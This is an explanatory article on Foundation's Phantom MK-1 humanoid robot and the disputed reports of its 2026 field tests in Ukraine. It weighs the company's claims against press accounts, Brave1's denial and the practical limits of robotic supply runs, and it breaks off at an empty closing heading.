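# The Phantom MK-1 humanoid robot in Foundation's 2026 Ukraine field tests

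## The company, the robot and the reason for going to Ukraine

The Phantom MK-1 is a two-legged humanoid robot made by Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company usually called Foundation. Foundation says it sent two of the robots to Ukraine in February 2026 to test them at reconnaissance support and at carrying supplies in dangerous areas. Armies already had flying, wheeled and tracked robots. According to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Foundation described the trip as the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, and that claim is much of the reason the trip drew attention.

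Whether Foundation did so is now in dispute. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (November 2026) cited Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, as saying that the robots never crossed the border. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's programme for developing and testing defence technology, confirmed to Focal News that no demonstrations took place. Mike LeBlanc, one of Foundation's founders, later said by email that he had not meant to imply that the team had given one. Yet in May the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, had told CNBC that the testing proved the robots could do supply pickups, meaning trips to fetch food, ammunition or equipment from a drop point. Most public statements about the tests come from LeBlanc or Pathak.

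### The founders and the turn to defence

Pathak, LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi founded the company in April 2024. Pathak came from Synapse, which supplied banking services to other companies and filed for bankruptcy that same year. Sethi runs Tribe Capital, the investment firm that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million. LeBlanc had spent 14 years in the US Marine Corps and co-founded another robotics company, Cobalt. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes these backgrounds and recounts a June 2024 CNBC report that Foundation had claimed in its fundraising materials to have a promised investment and a $300 million order from General Motors. GM denied all of it, and LeBlanc confirmed the denial. Because of this episode, Foundation's claims need a second source more than most companies' claims do.

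Foundation Future Industries announced in December 2026 that it had dismissed LeBlanc "for cause" on 25 November. He is suing the company and Pathak for wrongful termination and unpaid wages, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). The two people who vouched for the Ukraine trip are now opponents in court, and the case may eventually make more details public.

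Foundation first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses, then moved towards defence during 2025. A former employee told Focal News that at least two employees quit over the change. By December 2025, in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025), Pathak was openly describing the robots' military jobs as surveillance, carrying weapons and ammunition to soldiers, and entering caves or buildings to look for enemy fighters. He also defended arming the robots, saying that refusing to do so "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't."

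That willingness sets Foundation apart from several other makers of legged robots, which have publicly opposed putting weapons on them, according to a BBC report that Hiru News republished in June 2026. Foundation claims to be the only US firm developing humanoids for a *broad* range of defence uses. The word "broad" matters because the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit laboratory, also builds humanoids with military funding, but for non-combat purposes. Foundation has not given up on civilian customers either. The Phantom was on trial in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore in early 2026, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME feature reprinted by the Ugandan magazine The Independent.

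### The Phantom MK-1 before the tests

Foundation unveiled the MK-1 in October 2025. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* describes it as designed specifically for military operations, which fits poorly with the company's factory business. The catalogue Humanoid Guide lists it as a general-purpose humanoid, which seems more accurate because nothing in its published specification is specific to military use.

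The Phantom MK-1 is about the size and build of an adult man. Foundation's specification page lists it at 1.8 metres and 80 kilograms, while most press accounts give its height as 5 feet 9 inches (1.75 metres). It has a black steel and plastic body and a tinted visor in place of a face. Its top walking speed is 1.7 metres per second (about 6 kilometres an hour), a brisk walk for a person. The Next Web gives the price as roughly $150,000, or $100,000 a year on lease.

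According to The Independent, a humanoid needs about 20 motors to move, and a minor fault in any one can disable it. The specification page lists 29 degrees of freedom for the MK-1, which is the number of independent ways its joints can turn. Foundation advertises the joints more than any other part of the robot. They use *cycloidal* gearing, in which an off-centre shaft pushes a lobed disc around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc shifts by only about one lobe for each full turn of the motor, so a fast, weak motor drives a slow, strong joint. Several lobes press on the pins at once, which spreads the load and leaves little slack in the joint.

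According to Foundation, the leg joints reach a peak torque, or turning force, of 160 newton-metres, about what a 16-kilogram weight exerts hanging from the end of a horizontal one-metre bar. The shoulders reach 119 newton-metres and the wrists 20.

Less than one newton-metre of torque is enough to turn one of the robot's joints from the outside. The joints give way when someone pushes on the limb, whereas many powerful gearboxes resist, and Humanoid Guide lists this under the robot's safety around people. The low resistance probably also explains the company's claim that the joints control their force "without sensors". In such a joint, the current the motor draws is a fair guide to the load on the limb.

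The arms end in five-fingered hands. The BBC's reporter, in the Hiru News reprint, found that the hands lacked strength and dexterity and that the MK-1 had "no proper wrists yet", although the company lists a torque figure for them. This is a serious limitation in a robot meant to pick things up, or one day to hold a rifle, but hands are a weak point across the industry.

The MK-1 has eight cameras that together give it a view in every direction. It has no LiDAR, the laser range-finding that many self-driving vehicles use. Leaving it out reduces bulk, but the software has to judge distance from images.

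Assembly Magazine wrote that the robot could handle stairs, uneven ground and confined spaces. Journalists who met it were more reserved. After a demonstration at Newsweek's offices, Miller (2025) judged in the magazine's article *Ultimate Warrior?* that there was "still a ways to go". At that point, three months before the robots reportedly left for Ukraine, their payload, power supply and weather protection were also well short of what a front line demands.

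### Teleoperation and Cortex

A person can teleoperate the MK-1 by wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracks their hands, and the robot mirrors their movements. *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall's hands-on report for CNET, describes a session at Foundation's headquarters in which the robot punched, walked, danced and fell over. Teleoperation lets a person decide every motion, but each robot needs its own operator and an unbroken radio link.

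The alternative is Cortex, Foundation's AI control software. A person gives the robot a goal, such as moving supplies or mapping the inside of a building, and the software works out the motions. Pathak explained its design to the BBC, in the report that Hiru News carried. Cortex pairs two AI models:

- The *reasoning model* interprets the goal and draws up a plan of action. Foundation trains it on examples of the particular task, in the form of videos, images and text.
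- The *world model* predicts how the surroundings will respond to what the robot does. Its training material is broader and includes internet video as well as data from the robot's own contact with physical objects.

If the goal were to bring in a crate from a doorway, the reasoning model would break the task into steps: walk to the door, crouch, grip the crate, stand up, turn, walk back. The world model would predict the effects of each step, for instance that the crate will tip if the robot lifts it from one side. Meanwhile, the robot would use its cameras to check what had actually happened and adjust. The BBC report describes the robot playing with children's coloured blocks. This "free play", as the company calls it, generates data for the world model.

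A weakness of the plan is that the robot, by Pathak's account, carries out tasks it has been specifically trained to do, and a battlefield is full of situations that nobody has demonstrated to it. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at IHMC, told the BBC that such systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet". The Next Web describes the MK-1 as combining independent operation with supervised teleoperation, with a stated aim to "reduce teleoperation needs over time", so a human operator was still part of the system in early 2026.

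In Ukraine, the choice between the two modes has practical consequences because Russian jamming regularly cuts the radio links that remote control depends on. The jamming has already pushed drone makers on the Ukrainian side towards machines that can finish an attack without an operator. A teleoperated humanoid would face the same jamming and would be standing in the open when it lost its signal.

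### Pentagon money and Eric Trump

By March 2026 Foundation had research contracts worth a combined $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, according to the TIME feature in The Independent. The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. One of them is labelled SBIR Phase 3. Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a federal programme that funds research at small firms, and in its third phase an agency can buy what came out of the earlier work. Phase 3 status isn't an order for robots, but the TIME feature says it effectively makes Foundation an approved military vendor.

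The same feature revealed that Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, was an investor in Foundation and its newly appointed chief strategic adviser. In April he and Pathak appeared together on Fox Business. The channel's *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented the money as a single, recently secured contract. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, responded in a social media post that Benzinga quoted. "This looks like corruption in plain sight," she wrote, and asked whether the Pentagon had become a cash machine for the president's children. A Foundation spokesperson replied through CNBC that Eric Trump had invested before becoming an adviser, and that he and the company shared a vision of bringing manufacturing back to the United States.

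The answer explains how Trump came to the company but leaves open whether his name helps it with the officials who award contracts, which is what Warren was asking. That depends largely on when the contracts began, and the $24 million is hard to trace. Focal News searched federal spending records and found no $24 million contract with Foundation. It found four contracts, worth $3.22 million in total, with a subsidiary called Boardwalk Robotics. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, reports that the $24 million stems from Foundation's purchase of Boardwalk in 2024.

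If Wilkins is right, it is harder to argue that Trump's role won the money, because the work behind it came with a company that Foundation bought well before he took the post. But it would also mean that the television announcement was misleading, because it presented old business as a new award. The records account for only about 13 percent of the $24 million. Some of the rest may have come through contracts held by IHMC, Boardwalk's research partner, which would not appear under Foundation's name. Until someone produces the contracts, the $24 million is best treated as the company's own figure.

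### Why test in Ukraine

Foundation followed other defence startups from around the world that have taken new systems to Ukraine to test them in real combat, a practice described by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. A test range in California can provide mud and stairs, but it can't easily reproduce an enemy who jams the radio, hunts anything that moves with cheap drones, and changes methods within weeks of meeting a new machine. Ukraine also has soldiers who use robots daily and can quickly tell a manufacturer what is useless. By early 2026 the country was launching up to 9,000 drones a day. LeBlanc told TIME that he had found "a complete robot war" there, in which people played a supporting role to the machines, the reverse of what he remembered from Afghanistan.

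Foundation said it wanted a "feedback loop" from the front. In this loop, the robot attempts a real job, something goes wrong, the engineers change the design, and the next version goes back out. Pathak argued in the TIME feature that humanoids, like drones and machine guns before them, must first reach "the hands of customers". In Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*, he gave the timetable as "validate this year and scale next year."

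Foundation also stood to gain a good deal commercially from being able to say that its $150,000 prototype had been to war. In the spring of 2026, the young company was seeking $500 million from investors at a valuation above $3 billion. The Next Web pointed out that its marketing, fundraising and Pentagon work all relied on the idea of a humanoid soldier. The engineering motive may still be real, but the announcement had value to Foundation whatever the robots went on to do.

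It is also unclear how much the company could have learned from the loop in time for the next model. The TIME feature appeared in March, weeks after the reported shipment, and already listed the main improvements planned for the successor, Phantom 2, which was then due in April. The company was probably planning waterproofing and bigger batteries before the two robots left San Francisco. LeBlanc did learn from what he saw of the war, mainly that Ukrainian troops sit in fortified positions and are most exposed to drones when they step outside. That helps show where a humanoid might be useful, but he could have learned it without testing one there.

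## What the two robots did between February and May 2026

No named person outside Foundation has publicly described watching a Phantom work in Ukraine. The record of the tests consists of interviews that Pathak and LeBlanc gave from March 2026 onwards and a far larger number of articles that repeat them. The interviews conflict on what the robots did. If Craig Smith is right that the robots never crossed the border, as Focal News reported in November, they were never tested in Ukraine. This section presents the accounts in order of date because details were added and dropped from one to the next.

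### The accounts from March to November

The first account was *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a TIME feature that The Independent reprinted. Campbell wrote that two Phantoms had gone to Ukraine in February, "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support", but gave no other details of their work there. The feature credits LeBlanc with taking Phantom to Ukraine and quotes him on the war he saw, but not on what the robots did. LeBlanc was at the San Francisco office when TIME visited in late February. If his trip came before that visit, he had little more than three weeks to get the robots into Ukraine, show them and return.

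On 3 April Semafor reported that Foundation "has begun tests in Ukraine" with robots able to inspect and transport weapons. The company was still training robots to survey enemy territory and planned to deploy them on the front line. Later that month The Next Web described "logistics runs and reconnaissance sweeps" in February, implying that the robots had already done both.

The fullest account, also from late April, is Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, in which Pathak described a closed pilot demonstration at an undisclosed location. He said the test focused solely on supply pickup and was meant to show that a two-legged robot can carry supplies from outside to inside so that no soldier gets shot at doing it. He added that he didn't want to "overstate" the pilot. He described explosions and power cuts during the company's visit to Ukraine,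 but the only detail he gave about the robots was their task. He also spoke of "significant interest" without saying whose.

CNBC followed with a report on 30 May. According to Ukrinform's summary, *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, CNBC mentioned the pilot demonstration and then "ongoing tests" of logistics in hazardous areas. The US government was backing these tests and Ukrainian officials were taking part, though Ukrinform did not name any agency or official. Pathak said the testing had already proved the robot's potential for supply pickups.

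In March, Ukrainian News' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* said in its headline that the robots would not hold weapons yet. By June, the Ukrainian military was testing two units, according to a BBC report in Hiru News, and Pathak said weaponisation was part of the testing.

Pathak gave another account in July, in an interview for Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, which retold the interview, the robots moved supplies in and out of buildings in Ukraine and mapped the interiors. That month, Will Knight of WIRED wrote only that Foundation "says" it tested the MK-1 with Ukrainian forces.

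On 24 November, *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described trials in non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. It attributed one remark about what robots would need for future front-line supply work to "eyewitnesses", but didn't name them or explain what they had witnessed.

### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | Task | Kind of event | Finished or continuing |
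|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, in The Independent (March) | Reconnaissance support | Robots sent to Ukraine | Unclear |
| Semafor (April) | Unclear | Tests | Just begun |
| The Next Web (April) | Logistics and reconnaissance | Testing in a conflict zone | Finished |
| Business Insider (April) | Supply pickup only | Closed pilot demonstration | Finished in February |
| CNBC, in Ukrinform (May) | Logistics | Demonstration, then tests with officials | Continuing |
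| BBC, in Hiru News (June) | Unclear, but including weaponisation | Tests by the military | Continuing |
| Euronews, in Politis (July) | Moving supplies and mapping interiors | Pilot programmes | Finished |
| InternetUA (November) | Logistics and reconnaissance | Non-combat trials | Finished |

Some of this may reflect a harmless change of plan. Campbell's word "initially" would fit if Foundation meant to try reconnaissance but ended up carrying boxes. But Pathak told Business Insider that the February test was solely about supply pickup, and by July he was apparently including mapping buildings among the tasks tested. Both statements can be true only if the mapping came later, and CNBC's report at the end of May, as Ukrinform retold it, mentioned only logistics.

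The press variously called the Phantoms' use a demonstration, a trial and a deployment, but Pathak's most detailed account fits only a demonstration. In a demonstration, a company shows an audience a task it has chosen, usually with its engineers standing by, and the event can be over in an afternoon. In a trial, the user runs the machine repeatedly and records what goes wrong. In a deployment, somebody relies on the robot to get a job done.

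The interviews also give no evidence that the robots were at the front. TIME wrote that Foundation "wants to get Phantoms onto the front line", which implies that they weren't there yet, and in late May Pathak still hoped to get them there within 12 to 18 months. He also defines a battlefield broadly, telling Business Insider that most places outside Kyiv count as one. Russian missiles and drones do reach the whole country, but by that definition a demonstration in a warehouse an hour's drive from the capital would count as battlefield testing.

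The claim that the tests lasted until May or later depends on CNBC's use of the word "ongoing" and the BBC's use of "currently". Nobody has described anything the robots did in March, April or May. If the robots stayed, somebody had to charge them, repair them and wear the headset, and Foundation hasn't said whether its own engineers remained or Ukrainian soldiers learned to do it. A simpler possibility is that there was at most one event, in February, and people described it in the present tense in later interviews.

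### What the two tasks would ask of a humanoid

Reconnaissance and supply pickup are very different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence that a robot can do the other. The explanation below is general and doesn't describe anything the Phantoms did.

Reconnaissance mostly consists of seeing, remembering and reporting, so a robot hardly needs its hands except to open closed doors. To map a building, it has to know where it is while it is still drawing the map. Satellite positioning fails in a basement, and jamming can disrupt it outdoors. The software therefore picks out fixed features in the camera image, such as the corner of a door frame, and uses their apparent shift to work out how far the robot has moved. Then it adds the newly visible walls to the map. Small errors add up, so a robot that misjudges distance by 2 percent is a metre out after 50 metres of corridor, unless it recognises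 a spot it has passed before and corrects itself. Darkness, smoke and the jolt of each step make this harder for a robot that depends on cameras. The robot must also deliver its findings, either by radio or by walking back.

*Supply pickup* depends far more on hands and balance. The robot has to find the right package at the drop point, crouch, grip it, stand up and carry it back through a doorway that the package may partly hide from view. If an 80-kilogram robot holds a 20-kilogram crate 40 centimetres in front of its ankles, it has to shift its own weight back by about 10 centimetres to stay upright, and keep adjusting as it walks and the crate sways. A fall might end the run, and sending a soldier out to fetch the robot would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

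At the MK-1's top speed of 1.7 metres per second, a round trip takes about a minute if the drop point is 50 metres away and almost ten minutes if it is 500 metres away. The robot is in view of any drone overhead for the whole trip, and it would move more slowly with a load on broken ground.

Radio control is a problem for both jobs. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, warned in May 2026 that ground robots are harder to control by radio than aerial drones because terrain, buildings and tree lines keep interfering with the signal. Euromaidan Press, which reported his warning in *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*, argued that the problem would be worse for a machine that also has to keep its balance.

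### What Foundation has not published

Foundation has released no test report. The gaps cover almost everything that an engineer or a quartermaster would want to know:

- The place, and the military unit if one took part. "Ukrainian officials" could mean anything from a brigade's drone team to a visiting delegation.
- The number of runs, and how many of them succeeded.
- The loads and distances. The 20 kilograms that appears in most articles is a general figure for what the MK-1 can carry, and nobody has reported a load that a Phantom actually carried in Ukraine.
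- The falls. TIME's reporter saw Phantoms crash to the floor more than once during a single visit to the company's own building, so a trial over several months without any would be remarkable.
- How much of the work a person controlled through the headset, and how much Cortex did by itself. A teleoperated pickup would mainly test the legs, the hands and the radio link, and would say little about the AI.
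- The power supply. The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw in San Francisco had no battery. A robot built that way would need a cable, which would make a run to a drop point a very different exercise.

An army at war has good reason to withhold the location and the unit, because naming either can get people killed, but that hardly justifies omitting the number of falls or the weight of a box.

### How the story grew in the retelling

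TIME had written that two robots "were sent", and other outlets went further. Levytska wrote in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Ukrainska Pravda) that Foundation had "handed over" the robots, which suggests that Ukraine took possession of them. UNITED24 Media based its headline, *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*, on what the company had told TIME. DefenseMirror had the most extravagant headline, *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*.

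Later articles also added to LeBlanc's biography. TIME credited him with over 300 combat *missions* in the Marines. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing* changed these to combat *flights*, and DefenseMirror then called him a former Marine Corps pilot. Militarnyi also presented a passage on the use of humanoids in bunkers as a direct quotation from LeBlanc, although most of it was TIME's own paraphrase.

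Some retellings of CNBC's report made the tests sound closer to combat. CNBC, as retold by other outlets, described logistics in hazardous areas. RBC-Ukraine's *Humanoid combat robots enter battlefield trials in Ukraine* (2026), published the same day as CNBC's report, first placed the trials "directly on the front lines" but later described the locations as high-risk areas. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* stayed close to CNBC, describing logistical tasks in dangerous areas. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war*, published on 3 June, cited Militarnyi and reported that the robots had mainly delivered ammunition and supplies to positions under fire, though Militarnyi's article doesn't mention ammunition or fire.

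Nearly all of the dozens of articles about the tests rely on the same two people at one company, though the articles appear to confirm one another.

### The "first known deployment" claim

Foundation claims to have sent the first humanoid robots into a combat theatre. In March, eWeek wrote more cautiously that the test "could represent the first known instance" of its kind on the front lines. Later writers were less cautious, including Euromaidan Press, which stated that the Phantom MK-1 was the only humanoid tested in real combat conditions in Ukraine.

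The wording is narrower than it seems, because a theatre, in military usage, is the whole region in which a war takes place, and a robot could enter one without going near the fighting. "First" applies only to humanoid robots. Fortune's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024), an AFP report, described four-legged robots that could look for mines and carry up to seven kilograms of ammunition or medicine, about 18 months before the Phantoms' reported trip. Wheeled and tracked robots were also there before the Phantoms, and some carried guns.

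With those limits, there is no known competing claim. The Next Web found that neither Russia nor China had used humanoids in combat, and no other company appears to have announced a similar trip. The word "deployment" is weak, because a closed demonstration would barely justify it, and if the robots stopped at the border, they were not deployed at all.

### What Ukrainian officials have and have not said

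Neither Ukraine's defence ministry nor any military unit appears to have publicly confirmed testing a Phantom. *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*, a March article by the state news agency Ukrinform, cited TIME, and the agency's later article cited CNBC. This reliance on American media is odd, since Ukrinform could presumably have asked the ministry directly, though wartime secrecy might explain it.

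In July 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 announced grants for Ukrainian-made humanoids, which gave officials an obvious occasion to mention the tests. The ministry's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* lists humanoid robots among the priorities for a fund of more than 100 million hryvnias. Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots to help Armed Forces* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and the head of Brave1, Andrii Hrytseniuk. Hrytseniuk justified the programme by pointing to progress in China and the United States. A trial in Ukraine would have been a better argument, but neither man is quoted as mentioning one. That article and dev.ua's *Brave1 launches a grant competition for the development of humanoid robots* both add background about the Phantom, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for official confirmation.

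After its initial silence, Brave1 confirmed to Focal News that no demonstrations took place. That contradicts Pathak's account of a pilot demonstration, unless he arranged one with a unit or an official without Brave1's knowledge. He could have done so, since Brave1 isn't the only way to reach Ukrainian soldiers. But that wouldn't answer the objection from Smith, who was with the team and says the robots never entered Ukraine.

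### General Motors and the company's word

Foundation had previously made claims about a large partner, General Motors, and GM had denied them. In a 2024 fundraising document that CNBC obtained, Foundation claimed an investment and an order from GM. It also claimed that GM had opened its factories so that Foundation could collect data for training robots, according to CNBC's report, which NECN carried. "Our team is in their Mexico factory this week," the document stated.

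GM's spokesman, Darryll Harrison, called any claim of an agreement with Foundation "fabricated". GM had met Foundation's executives a few times but had allowed no data collection. LeBlanc told CNBC he was embarrassed that such marketing materials existed. Pathak didn't respond to CNBC's messages. By then the pitch had gone out to an email group of about 1,500 start-up executives and investors.

The Ukraine account uncomfortably resembles the GM claims, which began with a handful of real meetings that the document presented as a partnership with work already under way at a named site. Members of the team do seem to have traveled to Ukraine, but what happened there is disputed. LeBlanc distanced himself from both accounts. He is now opposing the company in court and has his own reasons to do so, but Smith and Brave1 have no known stake in that dispute.

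The claim of US government backing is also poorly supported. When WIRED asked about Foundation's government contracts, the company gave details of five, two inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through IHMC. Knight concluded that Foundation didn't appear to have won any new government money on its own. Nobody has named an American agency that paid for or approved a trip to Ukraine.

The modesty of Pathak's account counts somewhat in his favour. If he had invented a battlefield trial, he might have claimed something more impressive than carrying supplies indoors, and he volunteered to Business Insider that robot soldiers still needed longer battery life and protection from water, dust and shock. But he could have known about those limitations without a trial in Ukraine. Until Foundation produces a dated video, a shipping record or a Ukrainian witness, Smith's account is more believable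 than Pathak's, because Smith travelled with the team and Brave1's answer fits what he said.

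## The company's case: robots can take over dangerous supply runs

Foundation's case for sending humanoids to war is older than the disputed trip to Ukraine, and much of it doesn't depend on what happened there. In a podcast interview from Thanksgiving 2025, John Koetsier's *Terminator?*, Pathak said that robots should take on military work that is too dull for people, too dangerous for them or beyond their abilities. The war gave him and LeBlanc a specific job to build the case around, which was fetching supplies. Put in order, their argument has four steps:

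1. Soldiers in dug-in positions are most exposed to drones when they go out for supplies.
2. A robot that makes the trip instead removes that exposure.
3. The MK-1 has shown that a humanoid can do such pickups.
4. Better versions should therefore take over the job.

Both founders make this case on moral grounds. In the CNBC interview that Ukrinform summarised, Pathak called replacing people in dangerous jobs "the highest net good" that robotics can produce. LeBlanc argued in The Independent that robots feel no fear or fatigue and can work among radiation, chemicals or biological agents that would kill a soldier.

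### How dangerous it is to leave cover

The evidence for the danger is strong. Drones now watch and attack almost anything that moves in a belt along the front that soldiers call the *kill zone*. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) reports that the zone extends 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on each side of the line and that the vast majority of casualties occur inside it. It is also growing. *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands a Ukrainian airborne corps in the east, said the zone was 20 to 25 kilometres deep on each side and expected it to reach 30 by the end of the year.

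Soldiers in this belt spend weeks or months in cramped shelters that no vehicle can reach, according to DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026). Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine 2026* reports that drone threats along the supply routes have stretched some deployments to six months. The soldiers need food, water and ammunition throughout, and every delivery has to cross the same watched ground.

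Russia also deliberately attacks the supply system. In *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, describes a months-long campaign of drones and glide bombs. Some of the drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. ISW assessed that the campaign had opened gaps in some Ukrainian positions and probably helped Russian forces advance.

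A soldier caught in the open by a drone has little chance of getting away. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a soldier named Meskov, whose knee was shattered when a drone bounced off his helmet and exploded beside his leg. A Phantom walks no faster than a person, so it would be just as easy to hit. The advantage is that a hit would destroy a robot instead of harming a person, though the soldiers would still be waiting for their supplies.

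None of these sources gives a figure for soldiers killed or wounded while fetching supplies. Casualties in the kill zone also include people hit during assaults, evacuations and shift changes, or inside their shelters. It is reasonable to believe that supply trips are among the most dangerous routine tasks at the front, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how many lives a perfect supply robot would save.

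The depth of the kill zone also limits how much of the trip a Phantom could take over. The Kyiv Independent reports that vehicles often can't get closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions. At the MK-1's top speed, 10 kilometres would take more than an hour and a half each way. Pathak describes the task as carrying supplies "from outside to inside", which suggests a much shorter trip.

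The most plausible version of Foundation's case therefore covers only the last stretch of a supply run. An aerial drone or a ground robot leaves a package near the shelter, and a humanoid stationed inside goes out to fetch it. The distance may be only a few dozen metres, but a soldier would otherwise have to leave cover to cross it. Somebody would still have to get the 80-kilogram robot to the shelter.

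### Who still has to go outside

A supply robot protects soldiers only if running it doesn't send them outside for other reasons. Control is the easiest part to solve, because whoever sets the robot's destination could sit in the shelter, or much further away if the radio link held. Under full teleoperation, the operator's headset would block their view of the surroundings, so a small position would lose a lookout for a few minutes, but that is still safer than walking to the drop point.

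Recharging is harder. Pathak told Koetsier that Phantoms in a car factory worked three shifts a day, but they were plugged into the mains, inside a small work cell. A dugout has no mains supply and relies on whatever generators, fuel and batteries people can bring in, so the robot would use up some of the supplies it was there to fetch. Soldiers could recharge it without going outside, but if it needed a lot of power, the position would need more deliveries.

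The most serious difficulty is recovering a disabled MK-1, which weighs about as much as a man. The Kyiv Independent reports that soldiers carrying wounded comrades move slowly, and that Russian drone crews favour these groups as targets because one strike can hit several people. Soldiers hauling the robot would face similar risks.

Whether the robot reduces soldiers' exposure to danger depends heavily on how often it fails. Suppose a normal supply trip exposes one soldier for two minutes (two soldier-minutes), while dragging a broken robot back exposes four soldiers for four minutes (sixteen soldier-minutes). Using the robot would then reduce total exposure only if it broke down on fewer than one trip in eight, assuming soldiers retrieved it every time. These numbers are invented, but a heavy robot that falls often could plausibly put soldiers in more danger than they would face fetching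 the supplies themselves.

Leaving a fallen robot where it lies would remove almost all the danger to people, but it would be expensive. At $150,000 per robot and a loss on one trip in eight, each trip would cost almost $19,000 in lost robots, for about 20 kilograms of supplies. Russian forces could also capture an abandoned Phantom, and Militarnyi warns that captured robots can reveal sensitive data. A robot that could stand up again by itself would avoid much of this expense and risk. InternetUA lists that ability among the needs that the trials revealed, which suggests that the MK-1 didn't have it.

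### What a demonstration can establish

Ukrinform reported Pathak's central claim as being that the testing proved the MK-1's *potential* to perform supply pickups, while The Next Web, working from the same CNBC interview, wrote that it proved the robots "can perform" them. A single good run is enough to show potential, because it would mean that the robot's hands could hold that package and that it could keep its balance with that load on that ground. This is useful to know about a new kind of machine, and it would answer anyone who thought the task impossible.

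A short demonstration would reveal very little about how often the robot fails, and the case for replacing soldiers depends on that. A robot that fails on one trip in eight will still complete five runs in a row about half the time, so an audience that watched five clean runs could easily conclude that it was dependable. A robot that unreliable would need to attempt 23 runs in a row before its chance of completing them all fell below 5 percent, and the runs would have to take place in the conditions of real use, with mud, darkness and an awkwardly packed load. Without a count of attempts and failures, the Ukraine tests, if they took place at all, show at most that the robot has potential.

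The factory work might be better evidence than anything from Ukraine, because thousands of repetitions would test reliability far better than a demonstration. But the account of that work also comes from the company, and a robot in a fixed cell with a level floor avoids most of what makes a supply run difficult.

Foundation's conclusion also assumes that a better model can fix the remaining problems. Pathak told Business Insider that engineers could solve the main problems within a few years, and that within five to ten years humanoids could carry out complex missions such as seizing a target. But Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and emeritus professor at MIT, told WIRED that getting from a solid laboratory demonstration to a first deployment always takes at least ten years in robotics, and that humanoids are more than a decade away from working reliably in complex, unfamiliar places.

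The two forecasts partly concern different problems. A larger battery and better seals are ordinary engineering, and Foundation could plausibly deliver them soon. Brooks's estimate is mostly about a research problem, which is finding safe footing on ground the robot has never seen. A short, familiar path between a drop point and a door is about the easiest case of that problem. Foundation's claim about supply pickups is therefore much more believable than its wider claims about robot soldiers, though shelling can change even a familiar path overnight.

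### Stairs, ladders and low bunkers

This case applies equally to a robot on wheels. Ukraine already relies on such machines, which carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to the defence minister, as reported in The Star. Foundation therefore needs a separate reason to make its supply robot humanoid.

Foundation's best argument for a humanoid robot concerns buildings. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors of urban combat "were created for human movement". According to The Next Web, she thinks humanoids could have advantages there over tracked and four-legged robots. Legs can use separate footholds, such as steps, while wheels need a more or less continuous surface. A tracked vehicle can also climb stairs, but it needs room to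 turn on the landing. A machine with the width and reach of a person should fit wherever people routinely go.

LeBlanc says humanoids could also reach places at the front that drones can't, such as low bunkers. An anonymous roboticist who knows Foundation made a related case to WIRED for using humanoids to search houses, citing the American experience in Fallujah, Iraq. The roboticist said that soldiers still die when they first enter through a door, and that humanoids for that job are "so close to feasible that I'm surprised they're not already fielded". Pathak calls this role "first body in".

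Bondar's point about this type of place is sound, but it doesn't show that the Phantom can work there. A robot that is the right size for a staircase may still be unable to climb it while carrying a crate that blocks its view of the steps. A ladder is harder, because the robot needs its hands for the rungs and would have to carry the load on its back, where the weight pulls it away from the ladder. Brooks lists rubble on stairs and blocked doors among the obstacles that a combat humanoid would have to master in the laboratory before anyone took it further.

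LeBlanc's example of low bunkers is an odd one, because the MK-1 is 1.8 metres tall and would have to walk bent over. Walking with bent knees drains the battery, since the motors must constantly hold up much of the weight that the frame supports when a robot stands upright. A smaller machine might do better there.

The published accounts of the tests mention no staircase, ladder or basement. If the robots went in through a level entrance, a small wheeled robot could have done the same. The reported test therefore did little to show that the job requires legs.

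### Tools and vehicles built for hands

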